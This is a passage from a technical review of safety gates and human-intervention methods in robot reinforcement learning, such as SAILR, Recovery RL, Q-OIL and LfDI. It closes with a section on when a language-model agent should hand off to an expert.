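Other researchers have since used RLIF as a baseline, with less favourable results. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the original version on a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. For about 3,000 steps it did as well as a version that also received a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, but then it rapidly got worse. They suggest that the learner mainly learned to avoid interventions and had nothing to guide it to the goal.

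Even with the success reward, RLIF did worse on harder tasks than GAINS, Zhang and colleagues' own method. GAINS predicts the range of possible returns for each action instead of one average, and favours actions whose bad outcomes are less bad. It succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts at arranging boxes, a lead over RLIF that they put at 44 per cent. RLIF also did poorly at inserting a USB plug with a real robot, although this resembles the peg task on which it had originally succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues think that people intervened late or inaccurately because the plug was partly hidden from view. RLIF is sensitive to this because it puts the whole penalty on a single step. At ten steps per second, as in the peg task, a half-second delay moves the penalty five steps away from the mistake.

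The amount of data is another difficulty. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) compared methods given equal numbers of interventions. MILE trains a model of when a person steps in and what they then do, so it learns from both corrections and decisions not to intervene. It needed only 15 runs in most tasks, whereas RLIF had 500 in its original simulations. RLIF tied with MILE at inserting a peg but was unreliable elsewhere, and adding five expert demonstrations didn't close the gap on a drawer-opening task. The comparison favours MILE somewhat, because the simulated person intervened according to the same kind of model that MILE assumes.

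Teegavarapu and colleagues tested RLIF with four people supervising two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can. RLIF learned neither task within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. HIL, a method that uses task rewards and adds the human's actions to its training data, also failed at both. The lack of a task reward therefore can't be the whole explanation for slow learning. HG-DAgger made some progress but relied too heavily on imitating poor corrections.

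Q-OIL succeeded by reversing RLIF's signal. It keeps the task reward and adds a bonus to the steps on which the human acts, to encourage the learner to explore where people steer it. RLIF's penalty is meant to spread back to the steps that led to the takeover, but Q-OIL has to prevent its bonus from spreading this way, or the learner would come to value the mistakes that make a human intervene. It therefore trains one critic on the task reward alone and uses it to estimate the value of everything after the current step. A second critic adds the bonus for the current step only. Q-OIL also gives a small weight to imitating the corrections, and *Res-HIL* (2026) likewise trains on the human's actions while using the timing of interventions to shape the reward. Both methods treat imperfect corrections as worth learning from, provided that the learner has another signal for when to depart from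 them.

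## Can expert values limit accidents during training?

With a gate based on reward, a large enough gain can outweigh an accident. On a real road or robot, accidents during training often have to stay rare regardless of the reward. The gate can serve this purpose by making the same comparison with the risk of an accident instead of the return.

An accident counts as 1 and ends the run, and every other step counts as 0. The expected discounted total measures risk. R_E(s) is the risk if the expert acts from state s onward, and R_E(s,a) is the risk if action a is taken first and the expert acts afterwards. Both would be ordinary accident probabilities without discounting, and with a discount factor γ they are the probabilities of an accident on a run that also has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step.

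Wagener and colleagues use these quantities in the action-level gate of their method, SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement). Their backup policy, which plays the part of the expert, takes over if

R_E(s,a_L) − R_E(s) > ε

The subtraction is in the opposite order to the value gap's because a higher number is now worse. If braking carries a risk of 0.01 and pulling out a risk of 0.06, pulling out adds 0.05, so a gate with a threshold of ε = 0.02 hands over control.

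### Training to avoid handovers

The learner trains in a modified version of the task. When the gate fires, the backup policy steers the real car to safety, but the learner's record of the run ends there with a reward of −1. (RLIF also gives −1 for a takeover but lets the run continue.) Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stop after an accident, so a handover reduces the learner's total reward more than an accident would. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the learner without safety-specific changes.

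This works only if every state offers at least one action that the gate allows. Suppose one step earns a reward of 1 but leads to a dead end where the gate blocks every action. With γ = 0.99, taking that step is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is more than the 0 for standing still. The trained learner therefore drives into the dead end and crashes once the gate is gone. SAILR's gate avoids these dead ends as long as ε is not negative, because the lowest estimated risk among the actions can never exceed the backup policy's average estimated risk.

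### What SAILR guarantees

Let R(π_L) be the trained learner's risk when it drives alone. The first guarantee is

R(π_L) ≤ R̂_E(s₀) + (ε + σ)/(1−γ) + e

Here R̂_E(s₀) is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start of the task. The slack σ allows for a risk estimate that is too optimistic. It is the most that the estimate at one step can fall below the value implied by the estimate at the next step. The last term, e, is the gap between the learner's return in the modified task and the best possible return. During training, while the gate is still in place, the same bound, without e, holds for the mixed policy.

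The second guarantee compares the learner's reward with that of any other policy π*, such as the best safe one:

J(π*) − J(π_L) ≤ 2P/(1−γ) + e

P is the probability that the best policy, π*, would trigger the gate, with later handovers counting for less. Suppose π* overtakes, and pulling out adds more risk than ε allows. The learner's record ends whenever it tries to pull out, so it never observes the reward that would follow. If π* overtakes on one drive in twenty, P is at most 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the bound then permits a loss of 10 out of a possible 100. The proof supports a smaller factor, (2−γ)/(1−γ), which roughly halves the permitted loss.

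More training reduces e but not P. The loss from P disappears if the best policy never risks an accident, the backup policy is the safest one possible, and the gate's risk estimates are exact. Otherwise some loss can remain, and Wagener and colleagues argue that no method based on intervention can avoid it.

In return, SAILR's backup policy doesn't need to earn any reward and has to be safe only when it takes over at the start of the task. A policy that only brakes is useless on an icy slope, where the car would slide anyway. But if the drive begins on a dry, level road, the gate blocks a turn onto the slope because the turn would make relying on the brakes riskier. The gate tends to keep the learner in places where the backup policy works.

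### SAILR in simulation

In the first of two simulated tasks, a small robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of a line through the centre. The backup policy only braked. One version of SAILR estimated risk with neural networks, trained on 10 million examples of an action followed by braking, and used ε = 0.08. Two other versions predicted the braking with a model of the robot and used ε = 0. One of these models assumed half the robot's true mass. Over ten runs each, all three versions had fewer accidents during training than three rival methods that limited average risk. After training, the learners from all three versions also earned more reward and were safer than those from the rival methods.

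The second task rewarded a two-legged running robot for speed, provided that one part of its body stayed within a certain range of heights. With a backup policy that planned 16 steps ahead, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than competing methods, and a similar return to Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method for safe training. A cruder gate, which only predicted the height at the next step, prevented every violation in training, but its learner was consistently unsafe once the gate was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that this gate left some states with no permitted action.

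The gates in these tests used a cost that began to rise as the robot approached the limit, instead of counting accidents as 0 or 1, which made them step in earlier. When Wagener and colleagues went back to the 0-or-1 count in the first task, only the version with an accurate model combined safe training with a high return.

### Added risk or total risk?

SAILR's gate is relative, meaning that it responds to the risk an action adds, while an absolute gate responds to the total risk. Suppose every action, including the expert's, carries a 30 per cent risk. An absolute gate with a 10 per cent limit hands over control even though the expert can't help, whereas a relative gate leaves the learner in control, as in the earlier case of the car already sliding towards a cliff. If instead the learner's action carried only a 20 per cent risk, the absolute gate would still replace it with the expert's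 more dangerous one.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses an absolute gate. A critic estimates the discounted risk of the learner's proposed action, and when the estimate exceeds a fixed limit, a recovery policy trained only to lower that risk takes over. The limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.35, and the discount factors for risk were low. In one navigation task the limit was 0.3 and the discount factor 0.8, so even an inevitable collision would trigger the gate only when it was within about five steps.

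Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. The critic and the recovery policy first trained on data that included deliberate violations, such as steering straight into the nearest obstacle. Without this initial training, the method did much worse.

The remaining violations show how an absolute gate can fail. In a maze and in a task of pulling a block out from among others, the recovery policy was already in control for 83 to 98 per cent of violations. The gate had been triggered, but the recovery policy took over too late or couldn't avert the danger. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations, so the fault lay in the critic's estimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human when the recovery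 policy isn't good enough. An absolute gate suits that purpose, because a high total risk is a good reason to seek outside help even when the available expert can do no better than the learner.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, also judge a situation by its total risk, but their measure, 1 minus the learner's own discounted chance of reaching the goal, leaves the expert out. The human supervisor chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the program sets the threshold so that the riskiest 1 per cent of the states visited so far lie above it. A second test calls the human in unfamiliar states. To prevent rapid switching, the human keeps control until the human and the learner agree closely on what to do and the risk falls below its median.

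In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot trained with the full method succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when a human had decided when to intervene during training, and in 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either the risk test or the novelty test. The full method's advantage comes partly from having more corrections to learn from. It collected about 44 human actions per run, compared with 20 when the human decided and 8 without the risk test. The version without the novelty test collected 35, so the amount of data explains less of the gap between that version and the full method.

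Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when the participants watched all three robots and chose when to step in. This is good evidence that the gate saves human attention, but it does not limit danger. Its threshold is set to fit a budget for interventions, so it selects the worst 1 per cent of states whether the learner is nearly perfect or failing everywhere. Discounting also raises the estimated risk of states that are far from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to reach its goal in 150 steps has a "risk" of 0.78.

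### How small risks add up

A relative gate measures how much each action raises the risk from the learner's current state. Suppose a car edges towards a cliff, and each step raises the backup policy's risk by 0.04, starting from zero. A relative gate with ε = 0.05 never blocks a step, although the risk reaches 0.8 after 20 steps. An absolute gate with a limit of 0.1 blocks the third step.

But absolute gates can also miss risk that accumulates over many steps. Suppose the backup policy is safe, while each of the learner's actions has a 2 per cent chance of causing an immediate crash. If the risk estimate assumes that the backup policy acts next, it is 0.02 at every step, and neither gate fires. After 50 steps, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. Recovery RL's critic includes the learner's later actions, but with a discount factor of 0.8 its estimate is 0.09, well below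 a limit of 0.3.

SAILR's first guarantee allows for this accumulation through the term (ε + σ)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and the threshold of 0.08 from the first task, the permitted added risk is at least 8. In the second task, where ε was 0.2, it is at least 20. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the guarantee set no effective limit in either task, and the evidence for safety comes only from the low accident counts in the experiments. Keeping the added risk below 0.01 would require ε and σ to total less than 0.0001, which is hard to achieve with a neural network's estimates.

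Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, limit accumulated risk by setting a budget for the whole run. Their gate lets the learner act at step t only if the risk of its action, with the backup policy acting afterwards, is below an allowance ε_t. The allowances must add up to no more than the budget. The backup policy again needs to be good enough only from the start. They do not discount accidents, so a late accident matters as much as an early one.

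They state that the probability of an accident then stays within the budget if the backup policy's own risk from the start is also below it. This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose the budget is 10 per cent, split into allowances of 5 per cent for each of the first two steps. Whoever drives, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first step leads onto ice, where a crash is certain. This exceeds the first allowance, so the backup policy acts. If the car misses the ice, the backup policy has no risk of a crash from there, and the gate lets the learner take an action with a risk of almost 5 per cent. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 13.5 per cent. By the performance difference lemma, the correct limit is the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the allowances, which is at most twice the budget.

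A budget also makes the gate strict, because a 5 per cent budget spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows only 0.005 per cent per step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this too cautious and suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each action from the budget, then carrying the rest forward. Small allowances also take more data to check when the gate has to learn the dynamics from experience, since an allowance ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many visits to each state and action.

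In four small simulated tasks with known dynamics, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, a method that divides the risk among possible next states. RECREG's rate of safe runs met the target in three tasks and was 95.1 per cent in the fourth, where the target was 96 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli also argue that Recovery RL intervenes too often, because its critic estimates risk as if the mixed policy will continue. The critic can therefore rate an action as dangerous because a half-trained learner may act next, even if the action would be harmless with the backup policy taking over.

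### When reward pays for accidents

Xue and colleagues derive an accident bound for TS2C by merging safety into the reward. Each crash or departure from the lane has a cost of 1, and the gate uses the values of reward minus w times cost, where the weight w sets how much reward an accident is worth. Write C(π) for the expected discounted cost under policy π. Applying the guarantee for the whole drive to the merged reward and rearranging gives

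C(π_mix) ≤ C(π_E) + ε · P(learner acts) / (w(1−γ)) + [J(π_mix) − J(π_E)] / w

The first two terms resemble SAILR's bound, with ε/w as the accident cost that one step may add. The third term grows as the mixed policy earns more reward than the expert. Suppose the expert's cost is 0.1, the weight is 20, and the threshold permits a total loss of 1. If the mixed policy and the expert earn the same reward, the mixed policy's cost can be at most 0.15. If the mixed policy earns 10 more than the expert, the limit rises to 0.65.

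This happens because the gate uses only the merged total. A shortcut that gains 20 in reward and causes one extra crash leaves that total unchanged, so it doesn't trigger the gate. The bound is therefore loosest when TS2C outperforms a mediocre expert, as Xue and colleagues designed it to do. A larger weight tightens the bound, but a separate gate on risk removes the third term.

The bound doesn't appear to cover the intervention rule in TS2C's driving experiments either. The published algorithm trains its critics on reward alone, and the listed settings include no weight for accidents. With a medium expert, TS2C's learner still had a lower accident cost in training than learners trained by PPO or Soft Actor-Critic without an expert. That result supports having an expert who can take over, but it doesn't test the bound.

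### Learning from interrupted runs

Safety gates can also distort what the learner learns. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to good results, on the assumption that the learner chose them. When a backup policy chose some of them, the update pushes the learner in the wrong direction. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by updating the learner only on the steps it controlled, while still judging those steps by the return of the whole run. The paper proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the mixed policy's return, as long as the takeover depends only on the state. Its gate fires when a walking robot strays too far from upright. A value gate also depends on the action the learner proposes, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

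SAILR avoids the bias by ending the learner's record at the handover, although Daneshmand and colleagues list it among the methods that leave the bias uncorrected. As a result, SAILR discards everything that happens after the handover.

On three simulated robots, SafeExplorer's learners fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often during training than learners trained by standard PPO, and their final reward was at least as high. These results depend on having a working recovery controller. On the four-legged Ant, 8.7 per cent of recovery attempts ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the simplest robot. SafeExplorer still reached the required score in all ten Ant runs, while none of the five rival methods reached it in any run.

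Abrupt switching may itself destabilise learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a learner that often had to give way to a safe controller gradually became unstable, with growing errors in its critic. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps between the two controllers' behaviour in the training data, and proposes blending their actions smoothly. Blending is hazardous when there are two separate ways to be safe. For example, if the learner would pass an obstacle on the left and the safe controller would pass it on the right, the average of their actions would steer into it.

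## Do people take over when the value rule says they should?

Many of the experiments described so far replaced the human supervisor with a program, and some of these programs, such as RLIF's simulated judge, intervene according to a value rule. Cai and colleagues used a program because experiments with people take a long time and vary widely from one trial to the next. But the results apply to people only if people intervene in roughly the same situations as the programs do. AdapMen's test had a single driver, so it couldn't settle whether they do.

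Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the assumption with the eight people who supervised their simulated robot arm, all of whom were familiar with operating robots remotely. Their 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers scored each step with V* and Q*, the value functions of the strong reference policy for that task. The only reward was for finishing the task, so with a discount factor of 0.99, V* is about 0.99ⁿ when the reference policy needs n more steps.

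The learner's actions looked hardly any worse when people took over than at other times, although they should have looked worse if people were following a value rule. The ratio of the Q* of the learner's action to that of the best action was nearly the same in both cases. Recent history distinguished takeovers from other times much better. People tended to take over after V* had levelled off or fallen, and progress was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task.

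### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model a person as likely to intervene when

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ

Here k is how many steps the person looks back and δ is the least progress they will accept. The values k = 9 and δ = −0.158 best matched the human data across all tasks.

The progress rule can predict a takeover when a value gate that hands over at gaps above 0.05 does not. Suppose V* starts at 0.60 and the gripper drifts slowly away from a cube, so that V* falls by 0.02 at every step. Each action has a value gap of only about 0.025, so the value gate never fires. After nine steps V* is 0.42 and progress is −0.18, so the progress rule predicts a takeover.

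Now suppose the robot has carried the cube steadily towards its target, raising V* from 0.40 to 0.60 in nine steps, and then proposes to open the gripper, an action with a Q* of 0.30. V* exceeds Q* by 0.30, so the value gate hands over control before the cube falls. Progress is +0.20, so the progress rule predicts no takeover. Once the cube has fallen, the progress rule fires only after two further steps without recovery.

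The two rules are more closely related than these cases suggest. If the only reward comes at the end and each action has a predictable result, then

V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t) = (1−γ)V*(s_{t+1}) − (value gap at step t)

The first term on the right is the small gain from being one step closer to the finish. Summed over nine steps, the equation shows that the progress rule fires when the total of the last nine value gaps is large enough. The study is therefore consistent with people caring about lost value but judging it over a stretch of behaviour. One small movement of a robot arm rarely loses much value, so people can tell little from a single action. Pulling out in front of a faster car can lose a lot of value at once, and a driving instructor might well react to that one action.

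The fitted threshold also doesn't quite match the paper's description of people intervening when progress stalls. A robot that makes no progress scores zero, well above the threshold of −0.158, so the rule doesn't fire. Starting from a V* of 0.60, the rule fires only when the robot is about 30 steps further from finishing than it was nine steps earlier, which is a setback. Reward-DAgger tests for setbacks and stalls separately, and the fitted rule resembles only the setback test.

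Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three ways of predicting when people intervene. In the table, precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Prediction based on | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the human rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Value of the current action | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Recent progress | 17.5 | 60.6 |

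Progress is the best predictor, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. The value of the current action also predicts better than chance.

The researchers also tested whether simulated supervisors lead to the same ranking of training methods as real people. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The value-based supervisor made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people, and random interventions did the same for HIL. With the progress rule, the ranking was the same as with real people, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times. Those odds overstate the evidence somewhat, because two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, and the order of HIL and RLIF means little since both failed to learn with real people.

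The evidence has weaknesses besides the small number of participants. The researchers tuned and tested the rule on the same kind of data, and the paper describes both sets as "held-out" without saying whether they overlap. It also describes the participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the instructions partly account for the main finding. Finally, V* assumes that a strong reference policy finishes the task, but a person deciding whether to take over may consider how well they could finish it themselves. The study didn't test a value rule based on each participant's own skill.

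### Other reasons to step in or wait

People also seem to use more than one cue when they correct a real robot arm. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who watched the arm put shapes into holes and pushed it by hand when it went wrong. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted these corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. The paper concludes that people respond to the history of the motion, but both models received the whole sequence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history.

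Predictions improved when the researchers left out the robot's distance from the goal. This counts against a simple version of the progress rule, in which people track how close the robot is to its target. It doesn't rule out the version in Q-OIL, because V* measures steps remaining rather than distance, and a gripper can be very close to a hole but at an angle that will never work.

People's tolerance also depends on the robot's record. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 60 people, in which the arm was programmed to aim for the right hole in either 75 or 25 per cent of trials. People were more likely to correct the better robot needlessly and to withhold necessary corrections from the worse one. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and let some of its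 mistakes pass. A simulated supervisor with a fixed threshold applies the same standard to both robots. AdapMen's threshold does become stricter as the learner improves, though for a different reason.

Experience also affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could redirect it once per tunnel. Novices stepped in early, often because the robot had stopped moving, while more experienced operators gave it time to free itself. On average, the robot explored no more of the tunnel after a novice intervened than it would have alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

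Waiting makes sense if the robot is likely to recover. An operator who waits is estimating what the robot will do over the next ten or twenty seconds, but the value gap can't represent this choice, because Q_E is calculated as if the expert takes over after a single step.

### Learning from mediocre corrections

The corrections in the Q-OIL study were often poor. The ratio of 3.16 reported earlier can exaggerate small delays near the end of a task, since an action that turns one remaining step into three scores 3. But Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how far each whole intervention moved the robot towards the finish. In 83.0 per cent of interventions the robot advanced more slowly than under the reference policy, and in 30.1 per cent it ended farther from the finish than it started.

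In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained learner also chose different actions from theirs, with values at least as high. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left and the learner from the right. Copying the corrections too closely could therefore make a learner waver between two good plans.

Q-OIL instead relies mainly on its bonus for human actions. Its two critics train towards these targets:

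task critic: r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

optimistic critic: r + bI + γQ_task(s′,a′)

I is 1 on steps where the person acts and 0 otherwise, and b is a small bonus, set to 0.025 in the main simulations. The learner trains to choose actions to which the optimistic critic assigns high values. With a single critic, a 40-step intervention could add about 0.83 to the value of the state where it began, nearly as much as finishing the task. When Teegavarapu and colleagues merged the critics, success fell as they increased the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but it stayed stable when the critics were separate.

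In the tests with four people, Q-OIL learned best and needed the fewest interventions. In the tests on a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks, including unbuttoning a shirt. Q-OIL's success rate there was 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort.

The clearest comparison uses a two-armed robot and a competing method that lacks only the bonus and its extra critic. The researchers added both methods to the same pretrained policy and tested them on putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker.

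| Task | Method | Success (%) | Training steps under human control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Q-OIL | 50 | 18.1 |
| Bottle | Without the bonus | 0 | 25.2 |
| Beans | Q-OIL | 70 | 10.7 |
| Beans | Without the bonus | 30 | 23.8 |

These rates come from 30 attempts with the bottle and 10 with the beans, so the difference for the beans is only four attempts. The bonus treats all human actions alike, including those in interventions that made things worse. In simulations with perfect corrections, most methods did well, including those based on imitation. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections came from the weakest experts.

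### Which actions caused the takeover?

A takeover shows that something went wrong, but the mistake may have come many steps earlier. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use both takeovers and their absence to infer which actions a person finds acceptable. Their method, EIL, fits a score Q(s,a), for which lower is better, to three conditions:

- Q(s,a) ≤ B for actions the person allowed, except those shortly before a takeover.
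- Q(s,a) > B for the last few actions before a takeover.
- Q(s,a_E) < Q(s,a) for the person's correction a_E and every other action a in the same state.

Spencer and colleagues set B, an arbitrary cutoff, to 0. Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size, and the learner picks the action with the lowest score. They treat these conditions as constraints on a value function, but the scores only need to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and rank corrections first. The scores don't have to add up over time as expected returns do.

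HG-DAgger uses only the third condition. Suppose a left turn at a fork always leads to a place where the person has to intervene. HG-DAgger can learn the correction perfectly and still keep turning left, because nothing in its data favours turning right. EIL's second condition marks the left turn as bad.

Spencer and colleagues tested both methods on a real one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp corner. HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control before it consistently avoided collisions, and EIL needed 311. But EIL's final steering was smoother, with a jerkiness of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted. In a separate racing game, an expert that scored similar situations inconsistently limited what either method could learn.

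EIL labels the steps just before a takeover as bad, and someone has to choose how many steps to include. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15, about three metres of driving, to match how far ahead the car planned. A distracted supervisor may take over much more than 15 steps after a mistake. Labelling a longer stretch would cover the mistake but also mark many harmless actions as bad.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured how much late reactions hurt learning, using a simulated humanoid robot and a program as the expert. With equal amounts of expert data, a learner trained with HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when the expert reacted quickly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

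Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that every action has a hidden cost and that the person intervenes when the costs of the last w steps add up to more than a tolerance α. These summed costs resemble the summed value gaps behind the progress rule, but Zhu and colleagues don't test the assumption. After intervening, the person rates how late the intervention was. Level 1 means a minor mistake, level 2 usually means a crash within ten steps, level 3 means an emergency, and level 4 means it was already too late.

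The ratings make it possible to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a level-3 takeover must have cost more than one that the person tolerated at level 2, because the first exceeded a higher limit than the second stayed under. A stretch that went uninterrupted at level 4 could have cost more or less than either, so the method doesn't rank it below them. LfDI trains a cost function to agree with these comparisons:

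P(stretch i cost more than stretch j) = exp(C_i) / (exp(C_i) + exp(C_j))

where C is the total predicted cost of a stretch. The training data never identify the guilty action. But if steady driving appears in both kinds of stretch and veering appears mainly in the costly ones, the function can fit the data by assigning the cost to veering. A second training signal adds random noise to the expert's actions and sets the cost equal to the size of the noise. The learner then trains to copy the corrections and to avoid costly actions in every state.

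The figures below show the share of drives that ended in a collision or other serious driving error in three simulated tasks with human supervisors.

| Task | HG-DAgger (%) | EIL (%) | LfDI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 | 100 | 34 |
| Roundabout | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| Intersection | 45 | 44 | 40 |

The large improvement on the highway depended on more than 2,200 interventions. LfDI also used unsupervised drives, which automatically counted as level 4 if they ended early. Its failure rate was 50 per cent without those drives, 58 per cent when the researchers replaced the person's ratings with the lateness they had asked the person to aim for, and 99 per cent without the noise signal.

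Zhu and colleagues raised the intended delay during training because they assumed that people watch a better robot less closely. Wang and colleagues found that people corrected a competent robot more readily. These can both be true if people pay less attention to a good robot but are less forgiving when they notice a mistake. LfDI uses a single number, α, so the effects of inattention and tolerance can't be separated.

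### Predicting when a person will step in

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, models the decision itself. The person can't see the robot's next action before it happens, so the model compares the person's own action with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s,a_H) − 𝔼[Q(s,a′)] − c )

Here a_H is the action the person would take, and the average is over the actions a′ they expect from the robot. The constant c represents the effort of taking over, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. In the paper's example, a robot hand is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose c = 1. If the jar is glass, the expected loss might be 2, and the probability of a takeover is then Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If it is plastic, the expected loss might be 0.5, and the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent.

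This is a value gate with a soft threshold, based on an expected action instead of the real one. MILE has no reward from which to calculate Q, so it assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). It follows that

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = ln π_H(a | s) − ln π_H(a′ | s)

where π_H is the person's policy. MILE can then train two networks on the record of takeovers and corrections. One predicts what the person expects from the robot, and the other estimates π_H and becomes the robot's new policy. The substitution brings back the weakness of a disagreement gate, though. If a cautious driver never overtakes, the model treats overtaking as very costly, whether the driver avoids it because of danger or out of habit.

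After four rounds of three runs each, with one person correcting a real robot arm, MILE fitted a block through a matching hole in 80 per cent of attempts. The other imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, the model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover. This is some evidence that values help explain human decisions, but the study didn't include a progress rule. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot recovers.

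Predicting takeovers could also free people from watching the robot. Most of the operators in the study by Jiang and colleagues preferred the robot to ask for help. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) calls this arrangement robot-gated, rather than human-gated, and includes Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) in that group. AIM's critic, whose scores measure disagreement, gets its first training data from two runs that the expert watches in full. After that, the learner asks for help when its action scores above the 95th percentile of the scores in its recent experience. It takes back control once its action is close enough to the expert's.

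With about 2,000 steps of expert control in MetaDrive, AIM's learner completed 82 per cent of test drives, close to the expert's 84 per cent. EnsembleDAgger reached 60 per cent and ThriftyDAgger 58 per cent. In a four-room grid world, AIM succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 42 per cent for ThriftyDAgger, and used about a fifth as much expert data. AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell to 57 per cent when it did not spread the scores back to earlier states.

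Cai and colleagues say that requests fade as the learner improves. But the threshold is a percentile, so it falls with the scores, and even an excellent learner would still trigger requests in roughly its worst 5 per cent of states. Those requests would be short, because control returns to the learner as soon as the two actions agree.

AIM's experts were all programs, and during the first two runs they intervened whenever the learner's action differed enough from their own. The critic's labels also depend only on differences between actions. If a person waited ten seconds before taking over, AIM would learn from the action they then chose, but the wait would have no label.

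## When should a language-model agent hand off?

A language-model agent works through a task one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file. The expert it hands over to is usually a person or a stronger model that costs more to run. The usual method is to estimate how likely the agent is to fail and hand over control when that probability passes a threshold.

Like the absolute risk gates for robots, this gate doesn't account for whether the expert can help. Two agents can be equally likely to fail even if an expert could rescue only one of their tasks. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, -1 for failure and 0 for quitting. Each task has ten steps left, with a penalty of 0.01 per step, and a handoff adds a penalty of 0.05. One agent keeps editing the wrong file. The other has overwritten some data, and success now depends on whether an old backup contains a copy.

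| Agent's problem | Agent succeeds | Expert succeeds | Continue | Hand off | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the wrong file | 10% | 90% | −0.90 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Overwrote needed data | 10% | 10% | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0 |

Continuing is worth 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.90 in both cases, but the agent with the wrong file should hand off and the agent that overwrote the data should quit. A gate that uses only the 90 per cent risk of failure would give the same result for both.

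Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose a different quantity, the *intervention advantage*. Let h be the history of the run so far, and let Q_a(h) be the expected utility of option a from that point, with all costs included. The advantage of intervention i is

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

τ is 1.55 for the wrong file and −0.05 for the overwritten data. The value gap is similar, but it is calculated as if the expert takes over after one more action, whereas here "continue" means that the agent finishes alone. If the agent can only continue or hand off, the sign of τ determines which it should do. If it can also quit, the gate has to compare the utilities of all three options.

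### Why a better failure score doesn't help

A failure score is well calibrated if agents with a score of 0.9 fail 90 per cent of the time. Developers often improve calibration with an increasing function that maps each raw score to a more accurate probability. This keeps the scores in the same order, so any group of runs that a threshold can pick out after recalibration, some threshold could already pick out before. If the two agents above both score 0.6, for example, recalibration might move both to 0.9, but no threshold can separate them before or after. Recalibration can still help a gate whose threshold is fixed in advance.

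In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, handing off was the best option in 46 per cent of the situations with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best in 48 per cent. The two kinds of situation were mixed across the whole range. One standard recalibration cut the calibration error of the agents' self-reported confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

### Running every option from the same point

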